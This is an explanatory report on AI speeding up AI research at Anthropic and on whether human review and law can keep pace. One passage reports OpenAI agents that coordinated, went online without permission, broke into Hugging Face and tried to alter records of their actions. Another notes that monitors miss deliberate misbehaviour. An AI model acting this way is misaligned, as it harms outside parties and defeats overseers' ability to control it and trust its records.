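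Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have started the acceleration. After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But 80,000 Hours explains that these causes cannot account for how long the acceleration has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also gives this figure.

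The 80 per cent applies to the increase in pace. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, the company would have reached 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI therefore multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). The same calculation gives a multiplier of about 1.2 at METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the old pace, and about 2.1 at its upper figure of 3.

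### No bottleneck in sight for a year

METR looked for a shortage of new algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments that could stop the acceleration within 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant one. If a shortage of compute for experiments were already limiting the gains from extra AI labour, as the compute objection predicts, progress should have sped up much less than it did.

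METR is not confident in this finding. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and more could change it again. A company may also not notice a limit until it reaches it. For example, a team that needs only 60 per cent of its chips for its experiments will not run short until its demand grows by two-thirds, which might take only a few months at the speed METR measured.

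### Evidence the public cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let METR publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, which many did. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret the evidence as a whole.

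Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

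Despite the redactions, readers can see how METR arrived at the figure of 1.9. But the redactions hide most of the support for the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, so readers have to take that claim largely on trust from METR, which has a good record and unusual access.

The index has weaknesses that are visible despite the redactions. It covers easily checked tasks, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. If the old rate was a quarter below what the company could otherwise have sustained, correcting for that lowers the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.4.

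If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, the company missed the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to 2024. That late start would explain a jump in late 2025 fairly well, but not a fast pace that continued through the following October.

METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, AI was still taking over more research tasks, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful models had become in practice.

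### Code and staff surveys

Anthropic published its own evidence in June, in *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits in early 2025, before the release of the coding agent Claude Code. The amount of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much as in 2024.

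These figures suggest that much of Claude's code is additional work. If an engineer's output rose from 100 lines to 800 and Claude wrote 80 per cent of them, Claude wrote 640 lines and the engineer still wrote 160. Some of the additional work is valuable. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have done it without AI, so it did not speed up existing research by four years.

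Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Thomas Kwa argued in a July note for METR (2026) that the figure still implies that individual researchers work more than twice as fast. The size of the gain depends on how much of a researcher's output comes from code. If code accounts for a third of it and the rest is unchanged, a standard economic model gives a twofold overall gain, the cube root of eight.

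Kwa also gives reasons why the true figure could be lower. AI code may take more than twice as many lines to do the same thing. Much of it may be low-stakes code worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code, and researchers may write some of it for fun. If AI code were exactly twice as long, the eightfold gain would shrink to fourfold, and the researcher's gain in the same model would fall to about 1.6 times.

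Staff estimates are higher. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By the autumn, in informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

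These figures are weak evidence. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting that AI would cut the time taken by 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers predicting 38 per cent, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions. People who like the tools may also be more likely to answer a Slack poll about them.

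Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sharply disputed the fourfold estimate. His reply, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, argues that a true fourfold gain would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner, but that the survey does not justify that conclusion. He wanted to know what question Anthropic had asked and how long people had spent answering. His own guess was about 1.55x.

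### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reasons backward from the measured acceleration to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. In three steps, she arrives at an estimate of perhaps ten times.

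Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithmic progress to more than double. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, the two contribute 1.61 and 1.79 a year on a natural logarithmic scale, or 3.40 together. Doubling the total to 6.80 while compute still contributes 1.61 leaves 5.19 for algorithms, 2.9 times their old contribution. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, algorithms must contribute 2.5 times as much as before. These results agree with Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

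Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas model, in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, and gives the two equal weight. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration in algorithms, a factor of 4 to 9. The equal weights are the argument's least secure assumption, because the answer depends so heavily on them.

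| Weight of labour in research | Labour needed for 2-fold faster algorithmic progress | For 2.5-fold | For 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7-fold | 3.7-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 6.3-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.3 | 10-fold | 21-fold | 39-fold |

Kwa guessed in July that overall progress would double once researchers were working about 3.5 times as fast, which is below Cotra's range. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double, this guess implies a weight on labour of a little over 0.7.

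If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, extra labour could at most double research effort, which is too little for a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms. Either compute and labour substitute for each other more easily than that, or something besides labour helped. For example, AI may have helped researchers get more out of each chip.

Cotra's last step raises her estimate to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find. Researchers who move faster use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the faster pace takes ever more labour. The correction could be much larger if research effort had to triple every year just to maintain the old pace, as Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply. After six months at 2.5 times that pace, the company would need 2.3 times as much effort as the earlier steps suggest, and therefore about five times as much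 labour. The total would then be more than 30-fold.

Cotra points out that her estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported. But reasonable inputs give estimates from about 3 to more than 30, so the agreement does not strongly confirm either number.

The table runs the first two steps forwards, from a labour speed-up to the overall pace of progress. The calculation gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, attributes 53 per cent of progress to algorithms, and makes no allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

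| Estimate of how much faster researchers work | Speed-up | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, with Mythos Preview | 1.55-fold | 1.1 times the old pace |
| Kwa's figure for doubled progress | 3.5-fold | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4-fold | 1.5 times |
| Cotra, autumn 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 times |
| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 12-fold | 2.3 times |

A fourfold gain for researchers can therefore coincide with overall progress well short of double speed, as Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. The table also shows why METR's finding made the staff estimates more believable. If Greenblatt's guess still held in the autumn, AI could have accounted for only a small part of a doubling.

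Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day outside the company. This is a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people working together never get ten times as much done. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, no matter how many people it hired.

She then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data is slightly slower, with Claude leading research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation by the end of that year.

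This is the weakest part of the argument. METR measured a change from one pace to another, and a year of data is too little to tell whether the acceleration is compounding or progress has moved to a faster but steady pace. Signs that some growth rates have risen again favour compounding, but most of the evidence for them is redacted.

### What the critics dispute

Some critics accept that progress has sped up but object to calling it self-improvement. Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" refers to. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions are still a small part. So it is a company of people and machines that has accelerated. Salvaggio's prediction that a closed loop would run out of new ideas remains untested, but progress can accelerate without a closed loop.

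Others distrust the source. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures in *When AI builds itself* were self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after Anthropic had filed to go public. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company announced on 28 May that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and on 1 June it confirmed a confidential filing for a stock offering. METR's report came out two weeks before the shares began trading on 19 November. A company whose product builds better versions of itself is attractive to investors.

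The timing is a good reason to discount Anthropic's own figures, but less of a reason to discount METR's. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. More importantly, its estimate was higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests had stopped showing improvements. If Anthropic had been trying to impress investors, it would have had little reason to claim a smaller speedup than METR later found.

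### What forecasters had expected

Most forecasters expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic's published estimate was at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Kwa had written in July that progress might double "in the next year or so", and METR dated the doubling to October. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team was also surprised, though he thinks they should not have been. He estimates that events are several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

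METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, started from the expectation that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. It treated dramatic acceleration as something economic models predicted and AI companies should prepare for. About a year later, METR was measuring an acceleration that most of its project team believed was real.

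Greenblatt's forecast may have been closer than it seems. If it concerned the effect of AI alone, it should be compared with the 1.7 calculated above, and METR's lower estimate, with a multiplier of about 1.2, falls within his range. Forecasts and measurements of "speed-up" are hard to compare because some refer to a researcher's work, some to algorithms and others to overall progress.

### Anthropic's threshold

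Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if that doubling is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. By the time it reaches the threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

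Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by mid-July. Anthropic first said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that in an amended version on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

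A day earlier, the company had published the technical documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, which says that this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the documentation concerns a single model, while the prospectus bases its determination on the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. The policy allows this, since the threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed.

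The prospectus deserves more weight than an essay because companies face legal penalties for false statements to investors. However, it reports a judgement about the future, and its threshold is less strict than it looks, despite the fixed number. The date can move by months depending on which past rate is taken as the fastest sustained one, when AI is judged to have begun contributing "much", or what counts as plausible attribution. By METR's central estimates, overall progress has doubled, but AI accounts for a multiplier of only 1.7. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how strictly the company interprets its second condition.

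### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and other companies have released different kinds of evidence. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss sped up much more in 2026 than Anthropic's index did, but OpenAI attributes only a small part of the change to automation. The two accounts may be compatible, because loss measures only pretraining, while Anthropic's index also reflects reinforcement learning and everything else that happens before release. The companies may also be at different stages of adoption. OpenAI says it aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028.

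The success rates of OpenAI's agents on real work rose steeply during 2026, and they are more comparable to Anthropic's data on coding sessions. Anthropic reported a 76 per cent success rate for Claude on its most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. The two companies' tasks and judges differ too much to show which company is ahead.

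At Google DeepMind, AI's best-documented contribution to its own development is still AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time. The saving is real, but it came from one project in 2025 and is weak evidence of the whole company's pace in late 2026. An assessment like METR's at either company would show whether Anthropic's acceleration is typical of the industry or partly the result of a late start.

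## Whether people can check AI work as fast as it is produced

Faster AI development gives people more code, experimental results and models to check, so whether oversight keeps up depends partly on how fast people can review them. If work arrives faster than reviewers can read it, either a backlog builds up or some of the work goes ahead unread, and both have happened since 2025.

### How a backlog grows

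Suppose a team writes 100 code changes a month and has just enough reviewers to read them all. AI then doubles the team's output every four months, while hiring raises review capacity by 20 per cent a year.

| Month | Changes written per month | Changes reviewed per month | Backlog | Months needed to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 106 | 165 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 400 | 113 | 881 | 7.8 |
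| 12 | 800 | 120 | 2,723 | 23 |

After a year, the reviewers would need almost two more years to clear the backlog, even if nobody wrote another change. If they abandoned the backlog, they could review 15 per cent of new changes.

A team that began with ten times as many reviewers as it needed would still run short after about 15 months. A one-time doubling of every reviewer's speed would delay the shortage by about four and a half months. Review can keep up only if its speed keeps rising as fast as output does.

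Output at real companies has grown more slowly than in the example. Anthropic's merged code per engineer took about two years to rise eightfold, compared with one year in the example. Real teams also rarely let a queue reach two years, because they start skipping some of the reading long before then.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that went through a milder version of the example. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double, within 12 months, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues can comment on and approve before it joins the main version. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

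The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-written. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

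| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together with the rise in volume, these shares imply that human reviewers commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. The number of reviewers grew by a similar factor, so each did about the same amount of careful reading. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

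Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than 63 hours from first commit to merging. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the delay shrank again in early 2026 because the company had begun sending many of them through AI review and automatic approval.

The share of pull requests that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. Developers who submitted AI-written changes also did not later open more bug fixes than the general increase in their activity would explain. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that many defects do not lead to reverts. Developers revert a change only after noticing a problem, and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain may not cause a noticeable problem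 for years. The flat rate could mean that AI reviewers had made up for the missing human ones, or that human review had never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. The company's data cannot separate these explanations because it changed how it wrote and reviewed code at the same time.

### More code than releases

Most programmers work outside companies with such targets. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

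| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links in the release process. People must also review the code, merge it and decide to publish it, and AI had sped up those stages much less.

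The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at the next stage is 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people. In the standard formula with equal weights, that value would cap the gain from a single stage at 26 per cent, however much code AI wrote.

Human review probably explains only part of the gap between code and releases. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the gap arises between lines of code and pull requests, before a reviewer sees anything. AI may write more lines for the same change, and people may use it for experiments they never meant to share. Reviewing and publishing happen in the remaining stage, where the increase falls from 2.5 to 1.3 times, but the data do not show which of the two held developers back. Demirer and colleagues also found no increase in the total use of new apps in four large app marketplaces,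 so lack of demand may be another limit. They could judge quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

### Security flaws found faster than people fix them

In computer security, people still have to deal with the flaws that AI finds. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic says this moved the bottleneck in cyber defence from finding flaws to patching them.

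A maintainer who receives a report of a flaw has to confirm it, write a patch and make sure the patch breaks nothing else. Many maintainers are volunteers with other jobs.

If each fix took one working day, 10,000 fixes would take one person about 40 years. Anthropic cannot skip the human step, because it cannot install patches in other people's software. The shortage of human attention therefore creates a backlog of unpatched flaws.

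### How far outside evaluators lag behind

Outside reviewers of AI companies face the same problem with whole models. Anthropic publishes a risk report, its own assessment of how dangerous its models are, every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. METR has reviewed parts of two editions.

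In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR published its review on 8 May and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

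METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. A lack of such reports takes months of public use to become good evidence, so it cannot help a company decide whether to release a model. By the time the review came out, Anthropic's researchers had been using the stronger Claude Mythos Preview for at least two months.

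The August report concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had not reached the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is meant to give early warning. METR's review did not come out until 5 November. METR found it plausible that the models had reached the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them had been low. It also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

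METR's review came 113 days after 15 July, which is long enough for time horizons to double once at the pace METR measured in November (every 3.6 months). By the time of the review, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and finished training still newer models. If outsiders can confirm an early warning only after a new generation of models has arrived, they have little time to act on it. But METR's review was unusually well informed because it drew on 11 weeks of access to company data, and a quicker one would probably have been less reliable.

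METR's other review of the August report was lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR expects later reviews to have different terms because Anthropic has since announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators.

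Outside evaluators are faster on narrower questions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and published summaries in June and September 2026. Such tests measure what a model can do and are less suited to judging a company's whole case for safety. METR is also running short of tasks hard enough for the best models.

Another remedy is to publish more often. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why the International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, added interim updates in October 2025. When the first edition came out that January, reasoning models were new and their implications were uncertain. Nine months later, millions of people used them every day. Interim updates shorten the wait between reports but do not make any single review faster.

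### AI that does the checking

The main reply to the worry about backlogs is that if AI can write code faster than people, it may also be able to review it faster. Companies are already acting on this. At Anthropic, where human code review had become a bottleneck by mid-2026, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it is merged into the codebase. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its website claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

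That is a good result, since those bugs had all got past Anthropic's engineers. Suppose 100 bugs enter a codebase and human reviewers catch 70. If an AI reviewer catches a third of the other 30, only 20 get through. To match the human reviewers on its own, the AI would also have to catch 60 of the 70 bugs they caught, or 86 per cent. Anthropic has not published what share of the bugs caught by humans its reviewer would also catch, or how often it raises false alarms.

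Greater volume also reduces the gain. If a company merges eight times as much code, with the same number of bugs per line and equally careful human review, then catching a third of the bugs that would previously have got through still leaves 5.3 times as many as before.

Scientific publishing has a similar shortage of reviewers and offers better data on error rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46 per cent of the human panel's specific criticisms.

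AAAI, a large AI conference, tried out AI reviews for its 2026 meeting and surveyed authors and committee members. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 54 per cent found the reviews useful and 20 per cent did not. But 49 per cent thought the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14 per cent disagreed. Fourteen per cent said an AI review had changed their assessment of a paper. The survey recorded opinions rather than measuring errors, and authors have an interest in how their papers are judged.

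AI has meanwhile made each human review harder. Reviewers used to take a long, well-written paper as a sign of months of work, which helped them decide where to look closely. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) points out that anyone can now produce such a text on demand, and that one author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle. He expects AI to end up reviewing what AI has written, and proposes that human reviewers mostly disregard the prose. He offers no new data. The same problem probably affects code, where tidy formatting and thorough comments used to suggest a careful author.

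### Checking the checker

When AI reviews AI, someone still has to find out how often the reviewer is wrong. Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to, because they may miss the same faults. If three reviewers each miss 30 per cent of faults independently, together they miss only 2.7 per cent. If they all miss the same faults, together they still miss 30 per cent.

AI reviewers seem to think alike. In the study of Nature-family papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two people and 5.1 per cent for a person and an AI. This makes it likely, though not certain, that AI reviewers also miss the same faults. The risk is greatest when a model reviews work by a copy of itself. Anthropic's safety case involves some such self-review, since its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section of Claude's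 comments on the assessment of Claude models.

People can estimate a reviewer's error rate by rereading a random sample of the changes it approved, but serious faults are rare. If one approved change in 1,000 contains a serious fault, a person who rereads 100 of them will find no serious faults about 90 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, people would need to reread about 3,000 changes, which would take the team in the backlog example 25 months at its capacity after one year.

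The sample size needed depends on how rare the faults are and hardly at all on how much code AI writes, so checking by sampling can keep up with rapid growth in output. Frequent new models are a bigger problem. Each one makes different mistakes, both as a writer and as a reviewer, so the old estimate no longer applies and the sampling has to start again. Planting known bugs and counting how many the reviewer catches takes far less work, but it tests only for the kinds of bug people thought to plant.

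Deliberate misbehaviour is harder still to catch than honest mistakes, and automated monitors at AI companies have already missed some of it.

### When review slows development and when it thins out

Human review limits the speed of AI development when work cannot proceed without a person's approval and the developer cannot change that rule alone. Patches for other people's software are the clearest example. Human choices about what to release may have similarly held back the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, although nothing forced anyone to review carefully.

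Developers that set their own review rules tend to review less. The company in the study by He and colleagues could decide which changes needed a human reader. Its target counted merged pull requests, which rose, while reverts stayed flat, so automatic approval appeared to do no harm. AI companies are in much the same position but have stronger competitors. Anthropic describes human code review as a bottleneck, and it has the power to remove that delay. Outside evaluation slows companies even less, unless they agree to wait for the result or the law requires them to test.

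Less review is sometimes sensible. A developer can undo a faulty change to a web page in minutes, so reading every such change is a poor use of an expert's time. But a mistake in the code that trains or tests a model can affect the model and anything the model helps to build, and reverting the code later would not undo those effects.

He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as output, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track the code that nobody reads. In the backlog example, people could read 15 per cent of new changes after one year but only about 2 per cent after two. By then, choosing which changes to review would matter much more for safety than hiring a few more reviewers.

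## How quickly laws, regulators and critics respond

AI companies can shorten or skip their own reviews, but not reviews the law requires. However, lawmakers work slowly, and AI can change a great deal between the first draft of a law and the day it takes effect.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave the standard account of the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book he co-edited. He saw two causes. Legislators write rules for the technology they know, so the rules become outdated as it changes. The legislatures, agencies and courts that could update the rules have also become slower.

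Responding earlier does not solve the problem, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and daily life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission thought the motor car's worst effect was the dust it raised from untarred roads, because dust was the problem people could already see. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could cheaply reverse.

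AI has gone from one side of this dilemma to the other in about three years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls thinking that the pause campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense. Models could not yet act as agents or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and removing AI from the company's research would have meant reorganising the whole company.

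### How long the laws took

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force 40 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through that period. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and they began to apply in August 2025. The duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

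American states moved faster. California's SB 53, introduced in January 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, was introduced in March 2025 and signed that December. It takes effect in January 2027.

The table shows how many times METR's time horizon would double during each delay, at the older pace of seven months per doubling and at the pace METR measured in November 2026.

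| Law | Proposed | Applies from | Months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 40 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 | 11.4 | 22.2 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

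Over 40 months, the time horizon grows about 50-fold at the slower pace and more than 2,000-fold at the faster one. In November 2026, the best public models had a time horizon of 27 hours. If a law proposed then took 40 months to come into force, models would by that time be handling tasks of about eight working months at the slower pace and about 30 working years at the faster one.

The 12-month figure for California makes the state look slightly faster than it was, because it leaves out SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction gives 23 months. Congress has not passed a comparable law. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* described independent auditing as slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and "congressional wrangling".

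The number of times time horizons double while lawmakers work shows how far one capability has advanced, but it is a poor measure of danger. Time horizons don't account for who can use a model, what systems it can reach or what safeguards it has. A model's horizon on programming tasks could double without making the model more useful to someone building a weapon, or a single doubling could be enough to let it break into a hospital's network. Some harms, such as job losses, depend on how widely people use AI, and businesses adopt new models much more slowly than AI companies release them.

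Numbers written into a law can become outdated faster than its aims. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, so some of the best models in the world may fall outside the definition. Bengio and colleagues warned in October 2025 that recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs, and that this mattered for governance. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definition each year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is easier to revise because the Commission can change it without a new law.

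### Responses that took weeks or months

The quickest responses came from people who already had access to the models and could act without a vote. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because the models might help someone build a biological or similar weapon. Bengio and colleagues explain that the companies acted under rules they had written beforehand, because they could not rule out this risk, though none had proved that its model posed it. This is a reasonable answer to Collingridge's dilemma, since a company can remove an unnecessary safeguard within days, though it can also remove one that is still needed.

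In another case, disclosed in July 2026, OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on separate cybersecurity tests. The agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended some of its training while it added security and monitoring. It later suspended training of its most advanced models again after finding more cases of bad behaviour, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), a Greek news report. OpenAI suspended training faster than any legislature could have, but legislatures had no say in when it resumed.

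Governments can also move fast when they do not need to pass a new law. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. A year later the two had jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Ministers and officials could set up the institutes within existing budgets and powers, and companies agreed to give them access to their models. But a new administration can change such a body just as easily. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name and narrowed its focus to standards and national security.

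In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A separate White House accord encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators, as Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### A year of progress in five weeks

On 28 September 2026, researchers from universities, policy institutes and several AI companies published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), warning that AI could soon automate most of the work of building AI, and that years of progress might then take months or less. The 22 authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning. InfoCom reports that they took part in a personal capacity. Chan had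 also led the paper recommending which figures AI companies should track.

One estimate is that progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months if AI did all the research, the returns to research (r) stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else got in the way. That is less than half the time the EU spent on its AI Act. At that pace, a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. A law that took as long as the EU AI Act would span 33 years of progress at today's rate, and one that took 12 months, as SB 53 did, would span ten.

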